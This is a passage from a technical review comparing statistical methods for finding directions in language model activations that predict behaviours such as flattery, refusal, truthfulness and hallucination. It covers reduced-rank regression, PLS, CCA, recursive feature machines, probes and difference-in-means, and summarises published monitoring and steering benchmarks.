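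Full-covariance RRR, which adjusts for noise in the outcomes, ranks components in the same order as CCA if it estimates the noise covariance from the residuals of the unrestricted regression. A component with a signal-to-noise ratio of s has an R² of s/(1 + s), which increases with s, so ranking by either gives the same order. In the example, the ratios of 2 and 5 become R² values of 2/3 and 5/6.

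Canonical correlation analysis does not account for how much the activations vary along a direction, and neither does reduced-rank regression without a penalty. This helps when data are plentiful but is a serious weakness when they are scarce. If the activations have more dimensions than there are graded responses, some direction fits any weighted combination of the grades perfectly, so every canonical correlation equals 1. In practice, researchers add a ridge penalty or run PCA first, and either step partly favours high-variance directions.

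### Predicting the activations from the outcomes

Targeted dimensionality reduction runs the regression in reverse. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues introduced it in 2013 in a study of the monkey prefrontal cortex. They wanted to know how neural activity changed with each variable in a task, such as the colour and motion of dots on a screen. The method fits each activation dimension as a weighted sum of the outcomes, which means minimising

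‖X − YB‖², with the solution B = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX.

Each row of B is a direction in activation space. It gives the average change in the activation when one outcome rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Researchers then usually make the directions perpendicular to one another.

The direction in which activations change with a behaviour can be a poor predictor of that behaviour. In the worked example, the row for y3 is (1.67, 0, 0.33), which points in the same direction as the first PLS component. It correctly describes the activations, since responses that score one unit higher on y3 are on average 1.67 units higher on x1. But x1 has a standard deviation of 10, and most of its variation is unrelated to y3, so projecting activations onto this direction recovers only 1.1 of the 5 predictable units of y3.

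The method inverts only a matrix with one row per outcome, so it stays stable with few responses. Near-duplicate outcomes are a bigger problem. If two sycophancy grades correlate at 0.97, the row for one describes how activations change when that grade changes and the other stays fixed, which almost never happens in the data. With a single yes-or-no outcome, the method and PLS both give the difference-in-means direction.

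Demixed PCA, which Kobak, Brendel and colleagues described in 2016, is designed for experiments with crossed conditions. Suppose a researcher writes 500 prompts on five topics and has the user state an opinion in half of the prompts on each topic. To isolate the effect of the stated opinion, the researcher replaces each row of X with the average activation for its opinion condition, minus the overall average. Similar averages isolate the effect of topic and the interaction between the two. If X_φ is the table of averages for factor φ, demixed PCA minimises

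Σ_φ ‖X_φ − XD_φF_φᵀ‖².

Each term is a reduced rank regression with averaged activations as the outcomes. The columns of D_φ are used to read the factor out of the activations, and the columns of F_φ are the directions in which the activations move as the factor changes. For a factor with two values, D_φ is a least-squares linear probe and F_φ is the difference between the two means. Demixed PCA thus separates the two kinds of direction that differed for y3 above.

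The design requirement limits its use for behaviour. A researcher can assign topics and opinions to prompts, but which replies are flattering depends on the model. If nearly all the flattering replies are about medicine, the average activation for flattery also reflects medicine, and averaging can't separate the two. Grades that vary by degree must first be divided into categories.

### Sliced inverse regression

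All the methods so far assume a linear relation between activations and outcomes. Sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, assumes only that the outcome depends on the activation x through a few scores,

y = f(u₁ᵀx, …, u_rᵀx, noise),

where f can be any function. The method never estimates f. It works as follows:

1. Whiten the activations.
2. Sort the responses by grade and cut them into slices, for example ten slices of 50 responses.
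3. Average the whitened activations within each slice.
4. Run PCA on the slice averages and convert the top components back to the original units.

The resulting directions maximise

uᵀCov(E[x | y])u / uᵀΣu,

the share of a score's variance that lies between slices. This is the same as CCA with each grade replaced by a label for its slice. Because only the order of the grades matters, the result doesn't change if a grader compresses the top of the scale.

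Averaging can also cancel a signal. Suppose flattery depends on the square of a score s, so that the model flatters most when s is very high or very low. If s is symmetric around zero, each slice contains about as many positive values as negative ones, so the average of s in each slice is near zero and the method misses the relation. PLS, CCA and RRR miss it too, since s and s² are uncorrelated.

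Sliced inverse regression also needs the inverse of Σ, and its guarantee holds only if the distribution of the activations meets certain conditions, which a normal distribution does. It suits one outcome at a time, because cutting ten grades into three levels each would create 59,049 cells for 500 responses. With a yes-or-no outcome, it uses two slices and finds a single direction, the same one as linear discriminant analysis.

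### The average gradient outer product

Gradients offer a way around the cancellation. The gradient ∇f(x) of a predictor f lists how fast its prediction changes as each number in the activation x increases. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines the gradients in four steps:

1. Fit a nonlinear predictor f of the outcome.
2. Compute its gradient at each of the n training activations.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a d by d table of products, and average the tables: AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
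4. Take the top eigenvectors of the average as the directions.

For any unit vector u, the number uᵀ(AGOP)u is the average squared slope of the predictor along u. The top eigenvector is therefore the direction along which the prediction changes most steeply, whether it rises or falls.

If f = a² + b for activation dimensions a and b, and a third dimension c has no effect, the gradient is (2a, 1, 0). When a and b are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average gradient is (0, 1, 0), which misses a because its positive and negative slopes cancel. The AGOP is then a diagonal matrix with entries 4, 1 and 0, so it recovers both a and b and gives c no weight.

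An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so researchers must choose which direction represents more of the behaviour. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) choose the sign that makes the scores correlate positively with the labels. For a purely symmetric relation such as a², that correlation is zero and neither sign is correct.

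If f is linear with weights w, its gradient is w everywhere, the AGOP is wwᵀ, and the AGOP's top eigenvector is the linear probe rescaled to length one. Summing the AGOPs for several outcomes gives WWᵀ in the linear case. Slopes measure change per unit of activation, regardless of how much the activations vary, so this method has the opposite bias to PLS and ranks (0.1, 0, 2) first in the worked example, as truncating the weight table did.

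### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) uses the AGOP repeatedly. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied it to language model activations. Its predictor is kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to the training activations. The similarity of x and z is

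K_M(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L),

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and M determines how much each direction contributes to the distance. In the first round M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The algorithm fits the predictor, computes its AGOP, uses the AGOP as the new M, and repeats. Directions that matter for the prediction count for more in each round, and the rest fade. The top eigenvectors of the last M are the components.

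*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) is a theoretical study of RFMs whose predictor is linear. In this case, repeated fitting changes only how heavily the fit penalises each direction. Some of an RFM's advantage over an ordinary ridge probe could therefore come from a better-adapted penalty rather than from nonlinearity.

### Monitoring results

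Beaglehole and colleagues trained detectors for hallucinated, harmful, toxic and untruthful text on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B. In one version, they used only the best layer. In another, they projected each layer's activations onto that layer's components and trained a final predictor on the scores from all layers.

The table gives single-layer results for Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are true cases) and recall (the share of true cases that the detector flags).

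| Task | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, hallucinated answers | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| HaluEval, transfer to general queries | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 |
| FAVA, hallucinations | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 |
| HaluEval-Wild, six types of query | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| AgentHarm, harmful requests | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| ToxicChat, toxicity | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
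| TruthGen, truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

The RFM beat both linear methods on four of the seven tasks. The last three tasks were also tested with two other models, making 13 comparisons in total. Against the better linear method in each comparison, the RFM won seven, tied one and lost five, including all three on ToxicChat. Its largest win was on AgentHarm with Llama-3.3-70B, where it scored 0.850 and logistic regression scored 0.731.

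Some of the wide gaps probably reflect where a detector's threshold was set. In the HaluEval transfer task, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.244 but classified 71% of texts correctly, compared with 82% for the RFM. A low F1 with a moderate accuracy usually means the detector flags too few texts, which a different threshold could correct. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the reported uncertainties of roughly 0.03 to 0.06 are larger than the gap between the RFM and linear regression.

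Combining layers helped linear methods as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best combination that included an RFM scored between 0 and 0.04 higher than the best purely linear one, though the comparison covered three combinations with an RFM and only two without. The paper also reports that its detectors did better than GPT-4o prompted to judge the text. On HaluEval's hallucinated answers, every probe in the table beat GPT-4o's score of 0.661, so the main benefit there came from reading the activations, and whether the probe was linear mattered much less. GPT-4o also scored 0.661 on the transfer task, where only the RFM, out of three probes, beat it, by 0.008.

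Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested RFM directions as monitors for 11 further concepts, such as whether a prompt asks for C++ or Python. On Qwen2.5-7B, scores on the RFM direction classified 98.9% of prompts correctly at the best layer, but a random direction reached 92.4% at its best layer, which suggests that many of these concepts are easy to detect. The gap was much wider when averaged over all layers, with 96% for the RFM direction and 66% for the random one. The comparison didn't include a linear probe.

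### Steering results

Beaglehole and colleagues steer models by adding the top RFM eigenvector to the activations at each layer. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B restate Python programs while steering the models towards JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. The RFM directions did best overall, followed by linear and logistic regression, while PCA produced no valid translations. All the methods did about equally well on translation between human languages.

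Davarmanesh and colleagues compared five methods on Llama-3.1-8B with a benchmark of 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and fields of expertise. They found each direction by contrasting prompts that began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" with prompts that had no such instruction. They applied PCA to differences between the two kinds of prompt, so unlike ordinary PCA it used the labels. The original work took activations from one fixed token in the template that ends every prompt. With that token, RFM directions steered 49.3% of concepts successfully, against 44.6% for logistic regression, 42.1% for difference-in-means, 40.9% for PCA and 40.2% for linear regression.

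The choice of token mattered more than the choice of method. Across four tokens in the template, the success rate of RFM directions ranged from 26.6% to 61.3%, and another method did slightly better with two of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose a token for each layer according to how much attention it paid to the instruction. This raised the success rate to 78.2% for the RFM, 74.4% for difference-in-means and 50.8% for linear regression. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention raised it further, to 94.8% for the RFM and 83.5% for linear regression. Linear regression gained 33 points from the better labels, more than the 27 points that had separated it from the RFM. All these rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the best result from several steering strengths for each question.

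Hsu and colleagues compared three kinds of direction on 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and refusal. They steered with either a fixed strength or one computed from the current activation. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Strength | Direction | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | RFM | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
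| Fixed | Logistic regression | 55.1 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Fixed | Difference-in-means | 46.8 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| Variable | RFM | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Variable | Logistic regression | 58.9 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Variable | Difference-in-means | 58.6 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 87.2 |

RFM directions did worse than logistic regression on all four models with a fixed strength, but came first on three and tied on the fourth with a variable strength. Each average comes from 550 test prompts, so its sampling error is around two points and most of the fixed-strength differences are too small to interpret. Random directions also became fairly effective with a variable strength, rising from 32.0% to 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, so the learned strength accounts for much of the success in the lower half of the table.

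The study by Beaglehole and colleagues appeared in *Science* in 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, according to MIT News, but the monitoring and translation results above come from the 2025 preprint. Both later comparisons share authors with the original study, so neither is an independent replication. Together, the results support RFM directions as a strong option for steering but don't show a consistent advantage over linear probes for monitoring.

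### The methods side by side

In the table, "any" means a method accepts one or more outcomes. The entries on activation variance describe each method without a ridge penalty.

| Method | Objective | Outcomes | Sensitivity to activation variance | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | minimise ‖Y − XUVᵀ‖² | two or more | none | duplicate or large-scale outcomes dominate |
| Principal component regression | minimise ‖Y − XU_pcaVᵀ‖² over V | any | complete | discards predictive low-variance directions |
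| PLS | maximise cov(Xu, Yv) | any | strong | picks high-variance directions with weak correlations |
| CCA | maximise corr(Xu, Yv) | any | none | can explain little outcome variance; fits perfectly when data are few |
| Targeted dimensionality reduction | minimise ‖X − YB‖² | any, without near-duplicates | strong | directions can be poor readouts |
| Demixed PCA | minimise Σ_φ ‖X_φ − XD_φF_φᵀ‖² | crossed categories | partial: errors count in activation units | needs balanced, assigned conditions |
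| Sliced inverse regression | maximise uᵀCov(E[x given y])u / uᵀΣu | usually one | none | misses symmetric relations |
| AGOP and RFM | top eigenvectors of the average ∇f∇fᵀ | any | slopes ignore variance | can pick steep directions along which activations barely vary |

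## How do the components compare with linear probes and difference-in-means directions?

Most research on behaviour-predictive directions deals with one behaviour at a time. For example, a researcher labels responses as flattering or not flattering and looks for the direction that separates the two groups. With only one behaviour, RRR with a ridge penalty is the same as a ridge probe. Single-behaviour methods differ mainly in how they handle variation within each group, which affects whether a direction is better at detecting the behaviour or at producing it.

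### Four ways to find one direction

The simplest direction is the difference in means, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, which is the mean activation of the flattering responses minus that of the others. It does not account for the spread of activations within each group.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1936, corrects for the spread:

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which is the covariance of the activations around their own class mean. This direction maximises the ratio of the squared distance between the two classes' average scores to the variance of the scores within a class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better.

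Ridge regression codes the labels as 0 and 1 and predicts them like any other grade. Let π be the share of flattering responses. For centred data,

XᵀX/n = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ and Xᵀy/n = π(1 − π)Δμ.

The term in ΔμΔμᵀ changes the length of the solution but not its direction, so a ridge penalty of nλ gives

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

This method is LDA when the penalty λ is 0, and it approaches the difference in means as λ grows, so the three methods differ only in the size of the penalty.

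Logistic regression models the probability of flattery as 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀx − b)) and chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. Under the same assumption of normal classes with equal covariance, the direction of w converges to the LDA direction as the amount of data grows. But with 500 responses in 4,096 dimensions, some direction usually separates the classes perfectly. The direction of w then approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes, as the penalty on the weights shrinks.

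LDA has a similar problem, because Σ_W has no inverse when responses are few. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that in this case, as λ approaches zero, the family converges to the part of Δμ at right angles to all the within-class variation in the sample. This direction gives every training response in a class the same score, which is the same perfect but meaningless fit that unpenalised least squares produces. Any comparison between a probe and the difference in means therefore depends on how heavily the researcher penalised the probe.

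### A two-class example

In an example with two activation dimensions, the flattering responses have mean (1, 0) and the others have mean (−1, 0). Within each class, both dimensions have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The second dimension has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it gives no information about flattery.

The difference in means points along (1, 0). Scores on this direction average 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and a threshold at zero classifies 84% of responses correctly.

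For LDA, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

Σ_W⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

so the discriminant direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference in means. The average scores on (1, −0.8) are still 1 and −1, but the variance within each class falls to 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.36. The standard deviation is now 0.6, and accuracy rises to 95%. The improvement comes entirely from the second dimension, which carries much of the same noise as the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second dimension cancels the shared noise and leaves the flattery signal as it was.

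Penalties between the two extremes give intermediate directions. The last column of the table shows how far a step of length one along each direction moves an activation from the unflattering mean towards the flattering one.

| λ | Direction | Accuracy | Movement along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | (1, −0.8) | 95% | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 92% | 0.93 |
| 4 | (1, −0.16) | 87% | 0.99 |
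| very large (difference in means) | (1, 0) | 84% | 1 |

A direction that cancels more noise detects flattery better, but moving the activation along it also changes the second dimension, in which the two classes don't differ.

### More than two classes

Suppose a grader sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and refusal. Y then has three columns of zeros and ones, one for each class. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) points out that regression on these columns is not equivalent to LDA. *An Efficient Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2012) describes one consequence, called masking. If the three classes lie in order along a line, the fitted value for the middle class is roughly flat, and one of the outer classes nearly always has a higher fitted value, so the regression may never predict a partial refusal.

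Optimal scoring avoids this by fitting a number for each class together with the regression weights. In the refusal example, the numbers might be −1, 0 and 1, so that a predicted value near 0 means partial refusal. Optimal scoring is equivalent to multiclass LDA.

RRR gives the same directions as LDA if the researcher centres each label column and divides it by the square root of that class's share of the responses. This scaling whitens the labels. RRR on whitened outcomes is CCA, and CCA on class labels is LDA. Three classes give at most two components, because the three label columns always add up to one before centring and scaling.

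The scaling matters when classes differ in size. If 90% of replies comply, 8% partly refuse and 2% refuse, the unscaled columns have variances of 0.09, 0.074 and 0.02, so predicting refusals can reduce RRR's error only slightly. After scaling, the variances are 0.10, 0.92 and 0.98. Refusals now have the most weight, but the estimate of their mean is noisy because only ten of 500 replies are refusals.

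### Filters and patterns

In the two-class example, (1, −0.8) is the best direction for detecting flattery, but it is not the direction in which flattering activations differ from the others. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave the standard account of this distinction in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They wrote it for brain researchers, who often trained a classifier on brain recordings and took a large weight as a sign that the corresponding brain area was involved in the task.

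Their simplest case has two recording channels. One contains the signal plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and the other contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier gives both channels weights of equal size, even though the second contains no signal. In another example, the channel without class information gets twice the weight of the informative one.

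Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter. A pattern shows how strongly, and with what sign, the signal appears in each channel. The filter belongs to a model that computes the signal from the data, ŝ = Wᵀx. The pattern belongs to a model that runs the other way, x = Aŝ + ε, with noise ε uncorrelated with the signal. They prove that each set of filters has exactly one matching set of patterns:

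A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹,

where Σ_x is the covariance of the data and Σ_ŝ that of the extracted signals. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to Σ_x w. In the two-class example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by the within-class covariance gives (0.36, 0), and multiplying it by the total covariance gives (1.36, 0). Both point along (1, 0), the difference in means.

The pattern of any least-squares probe is proportional to the difference in means, Δμ, because the probe's weights satisfy XᵀXw = Xᵀy, and Xᵀy is proportional to Δμ for a yes-or-no label. Researchers who want the pattern of a single behaviour can therefore compute the difference in means without training a probe. The probe's weights (the filter) point in the same direction as the pattern when the activation dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is far from true in a language model.

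The columns of U in RRR are filters. In the earlier worked example, multiplying the second component's direction (0.1, 0, 2) by the variances gives the pattern (10, 0, 2), which is the direction PLS gives. Someone who read the filter as the model's representation of hedging would pick x3, although the pattern lies mostly along x1. The outcome axes in V, by contrast, are patterns on the outcome side and can be read directly.

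A pattern describes how activations differ on average in a particular data set, so it too may not be the model's own feature. If flattering replies in the sample are also longer, the pattern will include length. Haufe and colleagues add that a pattern is only as good as the extracted signal it comes from. A sparsity penalty on the filter doesn't help, because a filter with few non-zero weights can still weight a channel that contains only noise.

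### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made a similar argument about language models. They considered activations that vary along a truth direction and along the direction of an unrelated feature, where the two directions are not orthogonal. Logistic regression then tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature, while the difference in means recovers the truth direction. They used the difference in means alone to probe new kinds of data. When the test data came from the training distribution, they multiplied the difference in means by the inverse covariance, which gives LDA.

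They then tested the directions by adding them to or subtracting them from the activations of LLaMA-2 models as the models labelled statements about the meaning of Spanish words as true or false. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. An effect of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant that the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones.

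In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions from statements about cities had an effect on false statements of 0.77 when found by difference in means and 0.13 when found by logistic regression. Difference in means did better in seven of eight conditions, although the probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two effects were closer, at 0.58 for difference in means and 0.55 for logistic regression.

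The two-class example shows how this choice of length can put a filter at a disadvantage. A step along (1, −0.8) that closes the gap between the classes' probe scores covers only 61% of the distance between the classes in the first dimension. The rest of the change in score comes from lowering the second dimension by about one standard deviation.

One result doesn't fit this account well. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference in means from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels. Probes from these data did worse than chance on some true/false sets, yet the direction had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model. They had no explanation for why the direction steered truth judgements so well when it detected truth so badly.

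### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering on a much larger scale, with a benchmark of 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts come from machine-written descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained without labels to express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

Each concept has 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the model under study wrote the rest. The detection test also includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues ran every method at two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

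To test steering, they added each concept's direction at 14 strengths while the model followed ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. They used half of the instructions to choose the strength and reported results on the other half.

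The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (logistic) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
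| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 themselves. It trains one direction both to detect the concept and to raise the probability of replies that contain it. The supervised steering vector is trained only to raise that probability. For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present.

The top three methods for detection did not differ significantly in their detection scores, but their steering scores differed by a factor of more than five. The difference in means steered better than the probe at all four sites, as the filter account predicts. However, AxBench did not convert probe weights into patterns, so it did not test that account directly.

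The SAE results show more clearly that detection performance is a poor criterion for choosing a steering direction. When Wu and colleagues chose each SAE feature by its detection score instead of its description, average detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. They acknowledge that poor feature descriptions account for part of the SAEs' weak performance. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues instead that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

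The rankings also differ because the detection task is fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914. When many directions detect a concept almost equally well, the detection score can't show which of them the model's later layers respond to. Different models also wrote the training texts, so any of these directions may partly capture the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's.

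All the steering scores for single directions are low. The difference in means beat the probe but scored only 0.239 out of 2, far behind prompting and also behind LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.741.

### Comparisons from 2026

AxBench compared separate methods, each at its best steering strength. Sadeghi and Becker varied λ to move in steps between the discriminant direction and the difference in means. They set the steering strengths so that every direction changed next-word predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount, which meant no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

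Detection was best when λ was about equal to the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times higher. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in means in all six combinations of model and concept at each model's main layer, and in 59 of 60 combinations in a sweep over layers. The rule that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour correctly predicted the range of the best steering directions in all six cases.

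How well the best detector worked for steering depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect than the difference in means. This gain disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third when the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering. For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question, the discriminant end of the family steered almost as well as the difference in means in Qwen and Gemma.

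These detection results differ from those in AxBench, where the probe and the difference in means tied. The most likely reason is the task, since true and false answers to a question use much the same vocabulary. Another difference is that Sadeghi and Becker used activations from the last token, while AxBench combined scores from all tokens.

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) found that trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 at the last token on questions from Twitter, compared with about 0.8 for the difference in means. On questions from Reddit, the probes were only slightly better, yet the trained and difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. When each direction was used to select the 20% of questions it ranked as most rhetorical, only about a quarter of all the selected questions were in both sets,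 so two directions with similar AUROC can flag largely different texts.

In other data, the logistic and difference-in-means directions nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 between them for compassion. For honesty, the similarity was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. Similarly close agreement may explain why Hsu and colleagues found only small differences between the two directions in most of their fixed-strength steering tests.

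*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested steering a model to answer in a chosen language, across 32 languages. It scored replies on whether they were in the right language and relevant to the question. With Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in means averaged 84.5 out of 100, a logistic probe 48.6 and LDA 23.6. Scores again fell with distance from the difference in means, but the methods used unequal data, with 10 million tokens per language for the difference in means and 100,000 samples per class for the probe. For English, French and Chinese, the probe scored within seven points of the difference in means.

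CLaS-Bench contradicts AxBench on prompting, which averaged only about 67 in CLaS-Bench. The advantage of prompting in AxBench therefore does not hold for steering in general. Still, asking for a language in the prompt worked better in several languages where the difference in means failed. For Maltese, an instruction in English scored 68.7, compared with 15.6 for the difference in means.

Good steering doesn't imply good detection either. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained an activation shift for each of the 500 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-2B. The shifts had an average steering score of 0.867, but as probes they reached an AUROC of 0.571, barely above chance. The supervised steering vector in AxBench, also a learned shift, detected concepts well but barely steered the model. Its poor steering may therefore be due more to how it was trained or scaled than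 to its being a learned shift.

Filters and patterns also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models on neutral text. A steering direction is a displacement, so the map from the source model to the target applies to it directly. A probe scores activations, so it needs the transpose of the map from the target to the source. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance, and transferred differences in means had 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance, so these results show a tendency at most.

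### One joint fit or several probes

The learned methods in AxBench fit each concept separately, so the benchmark provides no evidence on joint fitting. The case for RRR over a set of probes rests on statistical theory and on results from other fields.

The components can help most when the data are noisy. In the earlier worked example, RRR in effect averages the two flattery grades, y1 and y2, which halves the noise variance and improves the estimate as much as doubling the number of responses would. If the two graders' errors instead had a correlation of 0.5, the gain would equal that from only a third more responses.

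A joint fit also shows which behaviours share a component. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) uses the same components for all the outcomes, so a researcher can compare behaviours through the outcome axes. The weight vectors of separate probes are harder to compare because they are filters, and the angles between them depend on how each probe cancels noise. Two probes for the same behaviour can point in quite different directions if one uses a larger penalty.

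Separate probes do as well as RRR when data are plentiful, because each probe can estimate its direction accurately on its own. They can do better when behaviours have little in common. In the worked example, a rank-one fit misses y3 entirely, while a separate probe predicts it well. A low-rank fit is especially likely to miss a rare behaviour, because the behaviour contributes little variance to the total error. The researcher can add components, but this makes RRR more like a set of separate regressions.

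Separate probes are also more flexible, because each can use its own layer, penalty and data set. Standard RRR requires every response to have a grade for every behaviour, so a refusal data set can't simply be combined with a sycophancy data set. Pooling may be a mistake even when two data sets cover the same behaviour. Yao and colleagues trained probes for rhetorical questions on each of their data sets and applied both to the same texts. The probes transferred with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, but the overlap among their top-ranked texts was often below 0.2. One set of probes picked up a rhetorical stance across a whole argument and another picked up the syntax of individual questions, a difference that pooling the labels would have averaged over.

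A single behaviour may also need more than one direction, but an ordinary probe or a difference in means provides only one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method that steers with a subspace for each concept, and reports that it had the best average AxBench score of the methods compared, across three models and 50 concepts. The ranking held when replies also had to meet minimum ratings for fluency and relevance. The method's developers ran the comparison, which covers only steering. To find such a subspace with RRR, a researcher would first have to divide the behaviour into several aspects and grade each one.

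## What have outcome-targeted components revealed in language models?

In the clearest use of RRR on language model activations, Paris and Finn predicted human brain recordings from a model's activations for the words people were hearing. To study a model's own behaviour, researchers have mostly used probes for one outcome at a time, or differences in activations between contrasting sets of text.

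### Predicting brain recordings

Paris and Finn used three data sets. The last column shows how many recording sites they kept as outcomes.

| Data set | People and method | Material | Sites kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | nine, electrodes inside the skull | a 30-minute podcast | 1,200 |
| Cars 2 | three, electrodes inside the skull | a film with about 8,000 spoken words | 439 |
| Deep fMRI | eight, brain scanner | spoken stories over five sessions | 618,587 |

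The activations came from GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large, each at five depths from the input to the last layer. The controls were GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context, and a GPT-2 with random weights.

For each model and layer, they used RRR with a ridge penalty to choose k directions, refitted a ridge regression on the scores along those directions, and measured how well its predictions correlated with held-out recordings. They repeated the procedure for k from one to the full number of dimensions, roughly doubling it each time. They took the components from the ridge predictions. This does not exactly minimise the penalised error, but it probably matters little because they refitted the weights afterwards.

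To determine where the curve levels off, they took the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of performance across recording sites at each rank. They used percentiles because the curve for a single site is noisy and an average over sites can hide the weak ones. They defined the saturation rank as the smallest rank at which every percentile has reached 99% of its own maximum, ignoring any percentile whose maximum correlation was 0.005 or less.

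By this rule, RRR recovered full predictive performance with 1–3% of the activation dimensions (20 on average for the podcast data), far fewer than PCA needed. Regressions on a few RRR directions often predicted better than regressions on the full activations, which suggests that the discarded dimensions contributed mainly noise. Compression alone can't explain this improvement, because PCA didn't produce it.

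The saturation rank depends on the rule used to calculate it. When Paris and Finn dropped the 0.005 cut-off, it rose by about 1,000 for some combinations of model and layer. Weak sites are common in their data because they kept every site that at least one combination could predict. They kept 1,200 of the 1,330 podcast electrodes, although no single combination predicted more than 638. The advantage of RRR over PCA held at every threshold they tried and grew as the threshold rose.

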